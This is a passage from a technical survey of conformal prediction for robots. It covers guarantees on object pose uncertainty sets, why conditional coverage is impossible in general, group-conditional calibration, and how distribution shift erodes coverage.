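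The simplest conformal method scores the pose error directly, without using keypoints. *Adaptive Geodesic Conformal Prediction for Egocentric Camera Pose Estimation* (2026) does this for a camera worn by a person, with a score that combines the angle between the true and estimated rotations and the distance between the two positions. The prediction set contains every pose within the threshold of the estimate. The set is valid, and its size can vary with the difficulty of the image, but its shape is the same for every view. Calibrating the keypoints instead lets the shape vary with the geometry of each image.

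### From heatmaps to regions in the image

Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, start from a network that outputs a heatmap for each keypoint, a grid of probabilities over the pixels that add up to one. Let qₖ be the most likely pixel for keypoint k, pₖ its probability and yₖ the keypoint's true location. The nonconformity score of an image with K keypoints is

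s = max over k = 1, …, K of pₖ · ‖yₖ − qₖ‖.

Each keypoint's error is multiplied by the network's peak probability for that keypoint, pₖ, so an error counts for more if the network was confident. A calibration image's score is the largest of these K weighted errors, and the threshold τ is the usual quantile of the scores. If an image's score is at or below τ, all its weighted errors are too, so the prediction set is a disk of radius τ/pₖ around each detected keypoint. With a threshold of 0.6, a keypoint with a peak probability of 0.1 gets a radius of 6 pixels, and one with a peak of 0.02 gets 30.

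Yang and Pavone also give an elliptical version. It computes the mean and covariance of the 100 most likely pixels and measures each error relative to the heatmap's spread in the direction of the error. This suits a keypoint that the network can locate precisely across an edge but not along it.

Using the maximum makes the regions sensitive to outliers. If the network finds every keypoint but one, the one it missed sets the score for the whole image. The standard remedy in computer vision is a function that dampens large errors. Yang and Pavone prove that applying such a function to each keypoint's score leaves the regions unchanged, because an increasing function keeps the scores in the same order and the threshold depends only on that order.

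### From regions to a set of poses

The pose uncertainty set contains every pose whose reprojected keypoints all land inside their regions. Because the true keypoints are the reprojections of the true pose, the true pose is in the set exactly when all the true keypoints are in their regions. The set therefore has the same coverage guarantee, 1 − α. Gao and colleagues picture the object as a rigid frame. Each of its keypoints slides along a line of sight from the camera that must pass through the keypoint's region in the image, and the set contains every pose the frame can reach.

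The algebra is short. Apply a pose and the camera's calibration matrix to keypoint k, and call the three resulting coordinates a, b and d, where d is the depth. All three are linear in the entries of R and t. The keypoint appears in the image at (a/d, b/d), so for a disk with centre (u, v) and radius r the condition is (a/d − u)² + (b/d − v)² ≤ r². Multiplying by d² gives

(a − ud)² + (b − vd)² ≤ r²d²,

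a quadratic inequality in the pose. Each keypoint contributes one of these, plus the requirement that d be positive, since the object is in front of the camera. It is easy to check whether a given pose satisfies them all. It is much harder to find the middle of the set or its extent, because the set is not convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its members may leave it.

The set can also be empty, if no rigid pose fits all the regions. An empty set cannot contain the true pose, so under the guarantee it occurs with probability at most α, and the spacecraft can treat it as a sign that the estimate is unreliable (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026, *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*). The spacecraft has no such sign when the set misses the true pose but is not empty.

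To get a single estimate, Yang and Pavone average random members of the set:

1. Pick three keypoints at random, and a random point in each one's region.
2. Solve for the poses that put the three keypoints at those points.
3. Keep the poses that satisfy the conditions for all the other keypoints too.

A thousand attempts usually yield about 100 poses, and the method averages their rotations and translations. The average may lie outside the set. The error bound is the largest distance from this average to any pose in the set, calculated separately for rotation and translation. Since the true pose is in the set with probability at least 1 − α, the error stays within the bound at least that often.

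Finding the largest distance over a non-convex set is difficult, so Yang and Pavone use a semidefinite relaxation, a convex problem whose optimum a solver can reliably find. That optimum is never smaller than the true maximum, so the bound holds even when it is loose. Their second-order relaxation took about 8 seconds per problem and was almost always exact. A first-order relaxation took 0.1 seconds, but with α = 0.1 it never gave a rotation bound below 100 degrees, so neither is much use to an arm that has to react to a moving object.

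### The test on LineMOD Occlusion

Yang and Pavone tested the method on LineMOD Occlusion, which has 1,214 images of eight household objects partly hiding one another on a table. They calibrated on 200 images. The coverage targets were 90% at α = 0.1 and 60% at α = 0.4. The pose sets contained the true pose at rates generally within 5 percentage points of these targets, more often above than below. Differences of this size are not surprising, because with 200 calibration images the Beta distribution of coverage has a standard deviation of 2.1 points at α = 0.1 and 3.4 points at α = 0.4.

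The 200 calibration images were also among the 1,214 test images, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. At α = 0.1 the threshold is the 181st smallest of 200 scores, so it covers 90.5% of the calibration images. These are about a sixth of the test images, so including them moves the measured coverage about a sixth of the way from the coverage on the other images towards the target. If measured coverage were 85%, coverage on the other images would be about 84%.

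The argument for exchangeability is less secure. Yang and Pavone acknowledge that frames from a single video would break the assumption, because neighbouring frames resemble each other. They argue that these images are independent, and therefore exchangeable, because the photographers divided the hemisphere above the objects into evenly spaced pieces and took at most one image from each. But even spacing does not make images independent, since a photograph from one piece rules out another from the same piece. The 200 images would be exchangeable with the rest if they had been drawn at random from the 1,214, like the shuffled warehouse images. They come from *BOP*, a benchmark by Hodaň, Michel and colleagues (2018), which reduced some of its datasets to remove redundant images, not to draw a random sample. The measured coverage suggests that this did little harm here. Still, every image shows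 the same cluttered scene, so even a random draw would support a guarantee only for that scene.

Whenever the pose set contained the true pose, the actual error was below the bound, as the theory requires. Many rotation bounds were reasonably tight, but some reached 180 degrees, which is uninformative because two orientations can't differ by more than that. Yang and Pavone trace most of these to one object, an egg box that looks much the same from both ends. The annotators seem to have labelled its ends inconsistently, so the network's keypoints often differed from the labels by the length of the box. Calibration therefore produced regions about ten times as large as for the other objects. Yang and Pavone count this as a success because the huge uncertainty would alert a user. That seems fair, though the bound is still too loose for the robot to use in planning a grasp.

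The guarantee did not reduce accuracy much. With boxes from an ordinary object detector, the average pose had a mean reprojection error below 5 pixels in 57% to 62% of cases, depending on the version and α. PVNet, an established method without guarantees, reached 61%.

### An ellipsoid instead of a ball

An error bound given as a single distance from the estimated position describes a ball, which is a poor fit for a single camera because the camera measures depth less precisely than sideways position. Suppose a mug 10 centimetres wide is 1 metre from a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, so it appears 60 pixels wide. Moving the mug 1.7 millimetres sideways shifts it by one pixel in the image, but it has to move 17 millimetres away from the camera to look one pixel narrower. The same pixel error therefore allows about ten times as much error in depth as sideways. A ball large enough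 to cover the depth error has 100 times the volume of an ellipsoid that is long in depth and narrow across, and the extra space might keep a gripper away from safe positions.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation* (Shaikewitz, Georgiou and Carlone, 2026) therefore computes an ellipsoid, using a method called SLUE. SLUE surrounds each keypoint with a square instead of a disk, because a square's four linear inequalities are easier to handle than a disk's quadratic one. An ordinary solver estimates the pose, and SLUE then searches for a small ellipsoid centred on that estimate that contains the whole pose set.

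It does this with a version of a result called the S-lemma. Let x be the list of pose entries, write the conditions on the pose as g₁(x) ≤ 0, g₂(x) ≤ 0 and so on, and write the ellipsoid as e(x) ≤ 0. Suppose there are non-negative weights w₁, w₂, … such that, for every x,

e(x) ≤ w₁g₁(x) + w₂g₂(x) + ….

At any pose in the set, every term on the right is zero or negative, so e(x) is also zero or negative and the pose lies inside the ellipsoid. The sum also includes the equations that make R a rotation, whose weights can have either sign. Searching for the ellipsoid and the weights together is a convex problem. The first-order version uses constant weights and may return an ellipsoid much larger than necessary. Higher-order versions let the weights vary with x. They take longer to solve, but their ellipsoids converge towards the smallest possible one.

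Shaikewitz and colleagues tested SLUE on three datasets: LineMOD Occlusion without the egg box, 14 tabletop objects from YCB-Video, and CAST, a drone video of a remote-controlled car. For LineMOD Occlusion and CAST, they calibrated on 200 real images and, unlike Yang and Pavone, excluded these from the test. For YCB-Video, they calibrated on 2,000 synthetic images, which is easier to do for a new object but may break exchangeability.

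SLUE's position ellipsoids were often orders of magnitude smaller in volume than the balls from earlier methods, and they were longest along the camera's line of sight, as the geometry suggests. On LineMOD Occlusion, their median volume was 2.7 litres at first order and 0.29 litres at second order. For orientation, SLUE was clearly better only at first order. It took 39 milliseconds at first order and 548 at second, while Yang and Pavone's bounds took 238 milliseconds and 3.7 seconds in the same comparison.

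Gao and colleagues instead get their speed by sampling poses along the edge of the pose set and drawing the smallest ball around the samples, which takes less than 0.3 seconds on average. On LineMOD Occlusion, this ball was on average 92.8% of the size of a ball guaranteed to contain the whole set, computed with the much slower method in *Uncertainty Quantification of Set-Membership Estimation in Control and Perception* (Tang, Lasserre and Yang, 2023). But the ball around the samples can leave out a part of the set that contains the true pose, so the coverage guarantee is lost.

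### All the keypoints at once

SLUE also differs from the earlier method in its calibration, which matters more than the shape. Shaikewitz and colleagues calibrate each keypoint separately, so each square contains its own keypoint with probability 1 − α. The pose set needs every square to contain its keypoint, and the probability of that can be lower than 1 − α. This is the same problem as with the four sides of a bounding box, but with more parts.

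With 10 keypoints, each with a failure probability of α = 0.1, the failure probabilities can add up to 1, so the guaranteed coverage of the pose is zero. If the errors were independent, coverage would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Coverage reaches 90% only if the keypoints always fail together. Shaikewitz and colleagues make these points and add that, contrary to what Yang and Pavone claim, a pose set generally covers the true pose with a probability below 1 − α.

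That remark is correct for SLUE but not for Yang and Pavone's method, which it criticises. Yang and Pavone set their threshold from the worst keypoint score in each image, so the guarantee applies to all the keypoints jointly and there are no separate failure probabilities to add up. Chenni and colleagues, who use the same score with 11 keypoints, likewise say that the guarantee carries over to the pose because of this joint coverage.

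The measurements agree. The table shows how often each kind of region contained the truth in the tests by Shaikewitz and colleagues.

| Dataset | α | Single keypoints | Pose set | First-order ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | 0.1 | 90.9% | 56.5% | 86.5% |
| LineMOD Occlusion | 0.1 | 90.7% | 68.5% | 91.1% |
| YCB-Video | 0.1 | 93.0% | 72.9% | 90.9% |
| CAST | 0.4 | 58.3% | 5.6% | 19.5% |
| LineMOD Occlusion | 0.4 | 60.2% | 15.1% | 45.8% |
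| YCB-Video | 0.4 | 47.4% | 5.4% | 20.2% |

With calibration on real images, coverage for single keypoints is close to its target, but coverage for the pose sets falls far short. On LineMOD Occlusion at α = 0.1, the pose sets had 68.5% coverage, while Yang and Pavone's had about 90% with the same 200 calibration images and a similar network. The keypoint errors are evidently correlated, but far from perfectly. For CAST, which has 7 keypoints, independent errors would give 48% coverage, and the measured coverage is 56.5%.

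The ellipsoids contain the true pose more often than the pose sets they enclose because they are larger. Shaikewitz and colleagues call their coverage of around 90% at α = 0.1 a coincidence, and it does not hold at α = 0.4. These figures are for first-order ellipsoids. A second-order ellipsoid on LineMOD Occlusion has about a tenth of the volume, so its coverage is probably lower than the first-order ellipsoid's 91.1%, though it cannot be lower than that of the pose set inside it.

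The problem is straightforward to fix because SLUE's ellipsoid step works with any keypoint regions. One option is the Bonferroni correction, which calibrates each of 10 keypoints at an error rate of 0.01. With 200 calibration images, each threshold is then the second-largest error, so a couple of odd images can determine it. Another option is Yang and Pavone's maximum score, which uses the 181st smallest of 200 scores and is less sensitive to odd images. With either option, the ellipsoid would cover the true pose with probability at least 1 − α. It would also be larger, so SLUE's published volumes are smaller than a real 90% guarantee would require.

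Separate calibration does have the advantage of giving each keypoint its own threshold. *Max-Rank* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2023) shows how to keep both this advantage and the joint guarantee by comparing ranks, an approach the same researchers later applied to the sides of a box. For keypoints, the method would rank each keypoint's errors across the calibration images, take the worst rank in each image, and calibrate that. The resulting rank corresponds to a different error size for each keypoint. The paper proves that the method is never more conservative than Bonferroni, and the method gains more when the errors are more closely related. It was not designed for poses, but it seems well suited to them.

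Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Object Pose Confidence Region Estimation*, keep the maximum score and still obtain ellipsoids for rotation and translation. They calculate how small movements of the keypoints would change the estimated pose, and use this to convert the keypoint regions directly into ellipsoids. On LineMOD Occlusion, the rotation and translation volumes were 99.9% and 99.8% smaller than with Yang and Pavone's sampling. The calculation treats the relation between keypoints and pose as linear, which is accurate only for small errors. The guarantee on the keypoint regions therefore doesn't extend to the pose, whose coverage has to be checked by experiment.

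### Symmetric and half-hidden objects

All the keypoint methods assume that the robot has the right 3D model and that the object is in the image. They give no bound for an object that the detector missed. The bounds cover the pose that an annotator recorded, which is not always the true one. Shaikewitz and colleagues warn that the hand-labelled poses in both tabletop datasets are imprecise, and that small errors in a pose grow when reprojection turns them into keypoint errors.

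Symmetry is a harder problem because better labels would not remove it. Hodaň and colleagues explain that several poses are indistinguishable when the visible part of an object matches its surface in more than one place. Occlusion can cause this even for an object with no symmetry, such as a mug whose handle is hidden. Keypoints work badly in these cases. For example, a keypoint on one end of an egg box has an equally plausible location at the other end, but the disk is centred on only one of them. Shaikewitz and colleagues say that SLUE does not capture symmetry, so they left out a bowl from YCB-Video.

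Some networks represent several possible poses at once. *SE(3)-PoseFlow* (2025) describes one that generates many pose samples, which can form separate clusters when an object is symmetric or heavily occluded. A robot can use these samples to choose a new viewpoint that resolves the ambiguity. Such a learned distribution has no coverage guarantee of its own. For the egg box, the useful answer would be two small sets of poses, half a turn apart. An ellipsoid centred on one set has to stretch to reach the other, so it also includes all the orientations in between, which anyone looking at the photograph could rule out.

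## Why can a valid guarantee leave confidently wrong predictions in place?

The egg box failure was at least visible, because its keypoint regions were huge. When a network is wrong but confident, the prediction set can be small and still miss the truth, so the robot gets no warning. A conformal guarantee allows this because it limits how often the sets miss on average, not which inputs they miss on.

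Suppose the warehouse robot works around the clock, and 90% of its calibration images come from the day and 10% from the night. The threshold is 12 centimetres, as before. By day, the network's error stays within 12 centimetres in 95% of images, but in the dim light at night it does so in only 45%. The overall coverage is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90,

which is exactly what the engineers asked for. No assumption has failed. The robot meets the same mix of day and night images as in calibration, so the data are exchangeable and the proof holds. Yet at night the interval misses the true distance more often than not, and 55% of all misses come from the tenth of the images that the robot takes at night.

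Marginal coverage of 1 − α allows much lower coverage within a small group. If a group makes up a share p of the data, its coverage is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − α/p. With α = 0.1, that is 50% for a group with a share of 20%, and there is no guarantee for a group with a share of 10% or less. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme example of prediction sets that always cover the truth for nine-tenths of a population and never for the rest. Measuring only overall coverage would not reveal this failure.

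Engineers would prefer conditional coverage, a coverage probability of at least 1 − α for each input, such as a single image of a specific aisle in specific light.

### Why no method can cover every input

Building on a similar result in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012), Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every possible distribution from a finite number of i.i.d. examples. The result concerns inputs that individually have zero probability, as exact values of a continuous measurement usually do. For almost all such inputs, a prediction interval must have infinite expected length. In classification, each class must have a probability of at least 1 − α of being included in the prediction set, however implausible the class is. With the 80 COCO classes and α = 0.1, the set would contain at least 72 labels on average.

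The argument compares two warehouses that the calibration data cannot tell apart.

1. Take one input and a region around it so small that only one image in a million falls inside. With 1,000 calibration images, the chance that any of them falls in the region is below 0.1%.
2. Imagine a second warehouse that is identical except inside this region, where the true distance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000 metres.
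3. The calibration data from the two warehouses almost always look the same, so the method almost always returns the same interval for this input in both.
4. In the second warehouse, 90% coverage in the region requires an average interval length of at least 900 metres. The average must therefore be almost as long in the first warehouse, even if the network is accurate there to a few centimetres.
5. The figure of 1,000 metres was arbitrary. A larger one would force the interval to be longer still, so no finite average length is enough.

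The first step fails if one exact input makes up, say, a tenth of the data, because engineers can then calibrate on repetitions of that input alone. This exception is little help with cameras, because a robot practically never receives the same image twice, even though a digital camera can produce only finitely many images.

The result also depends on requiring the guarantee to hold for every distribution. Lei and Wasserman showed that if the distribution is smooth enough, a suitable method approaches conditional coverage as the dataset grows. Smoothness rules out the second warehouse, where the errors jump at the edge of a tiny region. But the engineers then have to rely on the kind of assumption about the data that conformal prediction was supposed to make unnecessary. Conditional coverage is also only approximate for any finite dataset.

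A more modest aim is to protect every group of inputs that makes up at least a share δ of the data. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that calibrating at a miscoverage rate of αδ is an easy way to do this. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the sets miss at most 1% of all images. If night images make up a tenth of the data, the sets miss at most 10% of them, even if every miss happens at night. However, this method requires a 99% margin on every image, day or night, and at least 99 calibration examples instead of 9. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better if it has to protect *every* group of that size, since the possible groups include whichever tenth of the inputs is hardest.

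The engineers therefore have to restrict the groups. Restricting them to sets of similar images, meaning all those within some distance of a given image when compared pixel by pixel, may not be enough. Barber and colleagues measure the richness of a collection of groups by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide up in every possible way. They show that if the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2, where n is the number of labelled examples, a method whose guarantee holds for all exchangeable data again gains nothing over the easy solution. For groups defined by distance in d dimensions, the VC dimension is d + 1. A greyscale image of 1280 × 720 pixels has 921,600 dimensions, so this barrier remains until there are more than 460,000 labelled images. Describing each image by just its brightness and the estimated distance to the object would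 reduce the VC dimension to 3.

### Which errors the score leaves uncovered

No useful prediction set can cover every input equally, so the choice of score largely determines which inputs are protected. A fixed margin, such as the robot's 12 centimetres, is the same for every input, so it is wider than needed by day and too narrow at night. A margin wide enough for the night would be too wide in all other conditions. But a fixed margin covers a 10-centimetre error however confident the network is.

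Margins scaled by the network's own uncertainty lack this protection, because each margin is the threshold times u, the network's estimate of its typical error. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the network makes a 10-centimetre error on each of two images. On the first it estimates u = 8 centimetres, so the margin is 16 centimetres and covers the error. On the second it estimates u = 2 centimetres, so the margin is only 4 centimetres and does not cover the error, although the fixed margin would have.

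Yang and Pavone's keypoint regions behave the same way, because their radius is the threshold divided by the network's peak probability. In the earlier example, the radius was 30 pixels at low confidence and 6 pixels at higher confidence, so only the larger region would cover a keypoint error of 20 pixels.

Yang and Pavone designed the score to be large when the network is "confidently wrong", but the threshold depends on the order of the scores, not on how large the worst ones are. In their test at α = 0.1, 19 of the 200 calibration scores lay above the threshold, and making these ten times larger would not have changed it. Confident errors tend to be among those 19. If they occur in 5% of images, they hardly enlarge the regions, and the robot will get small regions in the wrong place about 5% of the time. They raise the threshold much only when they are more frequent than α. The regions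 then grow on every image, as they did for the egg box, so rare confident errors are harder to notice than common ones.

Label sets have the same weakness. Suppose the network gives "pallet" a softmax value of 0.97 and the true class, "person", 0.01. If the score is one minus the softmax value and the threshold is 0.9, the set contains every class with a value of at least 0.1, which is only "pallet". Angelopoulos and Bates note that this score produces the smallest sets on average, but tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy ones too often. They also describe adaptive prediction sets, which add classes in descending order of softmax value until the total reaches the threshold. These sets are larger when the softmax values are more spread out. But with a threshold of 0.95, "pallet" reaches the total by itself, so the set still omits "person".

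Conformalised quantile regression does somewhat better with distances and box coordinates. The network learns to predict a low and a high quantile of the answer, and calibration adds the same margin to both ends of every interval. A confident prediction gets as many extra centimetres as an uncertain one. Angelopoulos and Bates generally prefer this to scaling by a standard deviation, because the network estimates the quantiles directly. The margin can be small, though, and can even be negative, narrowing every interval, if the predicted intervals are too wide on average.

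Engineers can look for confident errors by grouping labelled test examples by prediction set size and measuring coverage for each size. If single-label sets contain the true label only 80% of the time and larger sets contain it 99% of the time, a small set is a poor reason for the robot to act boldly.

### Separate thresholds for chosen groups

The most direct fix is to calibrate each group separately, as Timans and colleagues do for object classes. This method, called Mondrian conformal prediction, guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α within each group, as long as the groups don't overlap.

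If the warehouse engineers have 900 day images and 100 night images, the night threshold is the 91st smallest of the 100 night errors, which might be 40 centimetres. The day threshold falls below 12 centimetres, since 12 was enough for 95% of day images and the target is only 90%. The overall miss rate stays at about 10%, but the day rate doubles from 5% to about 10%. Engineers who don't want this can set a different α for each group, as Vovk points out. Keeping the miss rate at 5% by day and allowing 10% at night gives 5.5% overall, but the intervals become wider at night and stay the same width by day.

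Each group needs enough data of its own. At α = 0.1, 9 examples are enough for a finite threshold, but such a threshold is unreliable. With 100 night images, the true night coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. If the engineers also distinguish five kinds of weather at the loading gate and five kinds of object, they have 50 groups. Dividing 950 examples evenly would leave 19 in each group, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. Real data would be divided less evenly, and some groups, such as cyclists on rainy nights, may have no examples at all. Small groups also inflated the Cityscapes masks of Combes and colleagues.

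The robot must also know which group a new input belongs to, unless the group is the object class it is trying to predict. In that case, the method compares each candidate label with the calibration examples of that class, so it doesn't need to know the true class in advance. To identify weather or lighting, the robot needs a clock, a sensor or another network. If people sort the calibration images into "fog" and "clear" but a network sorts new images on the robot, any foggy image that the network classifies as clear will get the smaller margin. Using the same network to sort the calibration images restores the guarantee, but only for the images that the network classifies as foggy, which may exclude the worst foggy images.

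Groups can also be based on the network's confidence, because Vovk's version lets the trained model help define them. Engineers could calibrate separately on all images where the confidence exceeds 0.95. Coverage among confident predictions would then be at least 90%, which limits how often the robot is confidently wrong. Defining these groups requires no extra sensor or human labels. But this coverage is an average over all confident predictions, so the errors may still be concentrated at night.

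### Groups that overlap

A pedestrian on a rainy night belongs to at least three groups, which Mondrian calibration can handle only by splitting the data into every combination. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, avoid the splitting by building the threshold from several parts. For the robot it could be

threshold = b₀ + b₁ · [night] + b₂ · [rain] + b₃ · [person],

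where each bracket is 1 if the image belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. If b₀ is 10 centimetres, b₁ is 25 and b₂ is 8, a pallet on a rainy night gets a margin of 43 centimetres.

The method chooses the numbers by quantile regression on the scores. Its loss gives weight 1 − α to each centimetre by which a score exceeds its threshold and weight α to each centimetre by which it falls short. At the best fit, no small change to b₁ reduces the loss. This happens when a share of about α of the night scores lie above their thresholds, so coverage at night is about 1 − α. The same reasoning applies to rain, people, and all images together.

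Fitting only the calibration scores can still give coverage far below the target, because the new example took no part in the fit. Gibbs and colleagues therefore include it. Its score is unknown, so they refit the threshold for each candidate answer as if that answer were true, and keep the candidates whose scores are at or below the fitted threshold. For each group G, coverage is then between 1 − α and

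1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) · P(G)),

where P(G) is the group's share of the data. With four groups, 999 calibration examples and α = 0.1, coverage for a group with a 10% share is between 90% and 94%. For a group with a 1% share, the upper limit exceeds 100%, so the formula doesn't prevent very large sets. A version with some added randomness achieves exactly 90% for every group.

The guarantee also holds for mixtures of the groups. Suppose the robot's schedule changes so that 60% of its images come from the night, while the night images themselves stay the same. Overall coverage would fall to 65% with the single threshold of 12 centimetres, but would stay at 90% or more with thresholds that guarantee coverage for both day and night. Gibbs and colleagues prove more generally that conditional coverage for every input is equivalent to correct coverage under every reweighting of the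 inputs. Their method guarantees coverage for a chosen family of reweightings.

The engineers must still choose the groups in advance, and the robot must recognise them. Coverage at night and coverage in rain don't guarantee coverage on rainy nights, unless the engineers add that combination as another group. Refitting for every new image also takes time. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) lists this as a drawback and reports that the prediction sets were much larger than optimal in its experiments, partly because the guarantee is stronger. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to groups that depend on the true answer as well as the input, and to partial membership, so an image could count as 70% foggy.

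### Scores that learn from context

Engineers can train a second network to predict how large the margin should be, instead of listing groups. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) do this for object detection in *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*. Their small network takes 13 features of each predicted box, including its position, area, shape and the detector's confidence, and outputs a margin for each side. Ordinary calibration then multiplies all the margins by one factor. On COCO, BDD100k and Cityscapes, the intervals were 46% to 54% narrower than with standard conformal prediction, at about 90% coverage.

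The guarantee is still only marginal, so it doesn't show which objects get the narrower intervals. The training targets suggest that the largest objects do, since Kumar and colleagues aimed for 90% coverage on the smallest objects but only 85% on the largest. For a robot, the largest objects in the image are often the closest. The detector's confidence is also an input, so a confident error may again lead to a narrow margin.

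They also tested learned margins in simulated navigation, where the robot's sensors missed some glass, obstacles hid one another and the position estimate drifted. The robot reached its goal in 91.5% of trials with learned margins and 87.8% with a fixed margin. Its paths were 4.5% longer with learned margins than with no margin, and 12.2% longer with a fixed margin. With learned margins, it kept further from obstacles at doorways and corners and went closer to them where there was plenty of room. This is good evidence that learned margins can make better use of space. But the features describe only the obstacles that the robot has perceived. If it misses a glass wall, the passage looks wide and open, and the learned margin may shrink where the robot needs it most, while a fixed margin would stay the same.

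### Looking for failures that no group describes

Engineers may overlook groups that matter, such as images taken with dust on one corner of the lens or people wearing a new kind of reflective jacket. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) propose searching for coverage failures in labelled test data by training a classifier to predict from each input whether the prediction set will contain the truth. If conditional coverage holds at 90%, no classifier can do better than always answering "90%". If one does better on examples outside its training data, by more than chance would explain, coverage must depend on the input.

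The size of the improvement also estimates how uneven the coverage is. In the warehouse, coverage is 5 percentage points too high by day and 45 points too low at night, an average deviation of 9 points when weighted by the number of images. A perfect classifier would give this figure. An imperfect one would on average give a lower figure, so the estimate is a lower bound on the deviation. Braun and colleagues found that modern classifiers detect such deviations with fewer examples than the usual method of sorting inputs into groups and comparing their coverage, which needs many examples in each group.

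A poor result is therefore informative, but a good one may only mean that the classifier was too weak or had too little data. Some errors also can't be detected from the input. If glare makes a person in the aisle look exactly like a pallet, the classifier cannot distinguish that image from one of a real pallet.

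## What breaks exchangeability on a robot, and how much coverage is lost?

In the warehouse example, the robot met its 90% target only because it saw the same mix of day and night images as in calibration. If the owner runs it only at night, coverage falls to 45%. The network, the threshold and the night images haven't changed, but most of the calibration errors come from daytime, so a new error is no longer equally likely to take any rank among them.

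A distribution shift is any difference between the distributions of the calibration data and the deployment data. Some shifts do not reduce coverage, while others remove nearly all of it.

### Light, weather and sensors

Engineers often record calibration images over a few weeks of mostly good weather. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) point out in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* that bad weather persists for minutes and may be rare in the calibration data, so the images a car records on the road are not random draws from the calibration pool. Even if 5% of the calibration images show fog, a car that drives into fog will record only foggy images for a while.

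In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on images of fog, rain, snow and darkness from another dataset, ACDC. Average precision fell by up to 62.9% at night. Some of that drop may be due to ACDC's different camera and streets.

Fog usually causes a covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and true answer does not. An image of a pallet in fog still shows a pallet. A knock to the camera can change the relation itself. If the camera now points slightly further down, an image that used to correspond to a distance of 3.2 metres now corresponds to a shorter one. Slower changes can also alter the relation. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, lists hardware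 wear, sensor drift and operator behaviour among the reasons a conformal guarantee may not hold in deployment.

### New objects and new proportions

Marginal coverage also depends on how often each kind of object appears. In the datasets that Mahin and colleagues used, people make up 10% of the labelled objects in the clear-day training images and 29% in the night images. Suppose a detector's enlarged boxes cover 92% of vehicles and 72% of people. Coverage would then fall from 90% with the daytime proportions to 86% with the night-time ones, even if darkness made neither group harder to detect.

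Separate thresholds for each class prevent this loss, because a change in class proportions does not affect coverage within a class. They don't help with a kind of object that is missing from the calibration data. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) explains that no method can extend a distribution-free guarantee to such a class, because there are no calibration examples to compare a new one with. If the network also has no label for the object, as when the warehouse buys its first floor-cleaning robot, no label set can include the correct label.

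### Frames from the same video

A video camera can easily produce thousands of labelled frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Suppose engineers calibrate on 1,000 frames from five short videos, each with 200 frames of a single scene. In the extreme case, all the frames of a scene have the same error. With α = 0.1, the threshold is the 901st smallest error, which comes from the scene with the largest error. A new scene's error is equally likely to have any rank among the six scenes, so the threshold covers it with probability 5/6, or 83%. A 90% target needs at least nine examples, but the formula still gives a finite threshold because it is applied to 1,000 frames instead of five scenes. With a single video, coverage of a new scene would be 50%.

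One remedy is to treat each recording as one example. *CHAMP* (2024), a method for estimating human poses, uses long sequences from different videos instead of single frames from the same video. The study of two-armed robots uses the largest score in each run as that run's score. Runs can be exchangeable even when the moments within them are not, but there are far fewer runs than frames. An hour of video at 30 frames per second has 108,000 frames but only 60 one-minute runs, too few for α = 0.01.

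Correlation does less harm if it fades quickly. *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (2022) proves that the standard procedure loses only a little coverage when the data are stationary (their distribution doesn't change over time) and β-mixing (roughly, observations far apart in time are almost independent). A robot that patrols the same varied route for weeks may come close to meeting these conditions, but its misses can still come in runs. With 90% coverage, it might miss a person for three seconds in every thirty, which is more dangerous than missing the same number of scattered frames.

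### Shifts that the robot causes

A shift can also be closed-loop, meaning that the robot's own policy causes it. Suppose an engineer steers the robot down the middle of each aisle to record the calibration images. The planner later keeps close to the shelves to save time, so the camera sees pallets from half a metre away and at a steep angle, a view that hardly occurs in the calibration set. The warehouse hasn't changed, and the guarantee would still hold if the engineer were steering. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) compares the data a working robot observes to a time series whose distribution may keep changing.

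An interaction-driven shift occurs when people or other machines react to the robot. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give the example of a pedestrian crossing in front of a slow car. Data from such crossings are not exchangeable with data from a car that accelerates, because the acceleration affects the pedestrian's decision to cross. The error bound can also lead to a reaction. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, describes robots that change their behaviour to allow for uncertainty, which causes the agents around them to respond. People's habits can also vary for reasons unrelated to the robot. *When Environments Shift* (2026) includes traffic density and social norms among its causes of shift, so a delivery robot calibrated in one city may predict pedestrians badly in another.

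### A bound on the loss

These different causes all affect coverage by changing the distribution of the scores. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* uses this fact to give a short proof of how much coverage a shift can remove. The proof uses the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same value.

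1. Once the engineers have fixed the threshold, the prediction set contains the truth exactly when the new score is at or below it. This is a single event.
2. Let d be the total-variation distance between the calibration scores and the deployment scores. The probability of the event can differ by at most d between calibration and deployment.
3. Under the calibration distribution, the probability is at least 1 − α on average over calibration sets.

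Therefore

coverage in deployment ≥ 1 − α − d.

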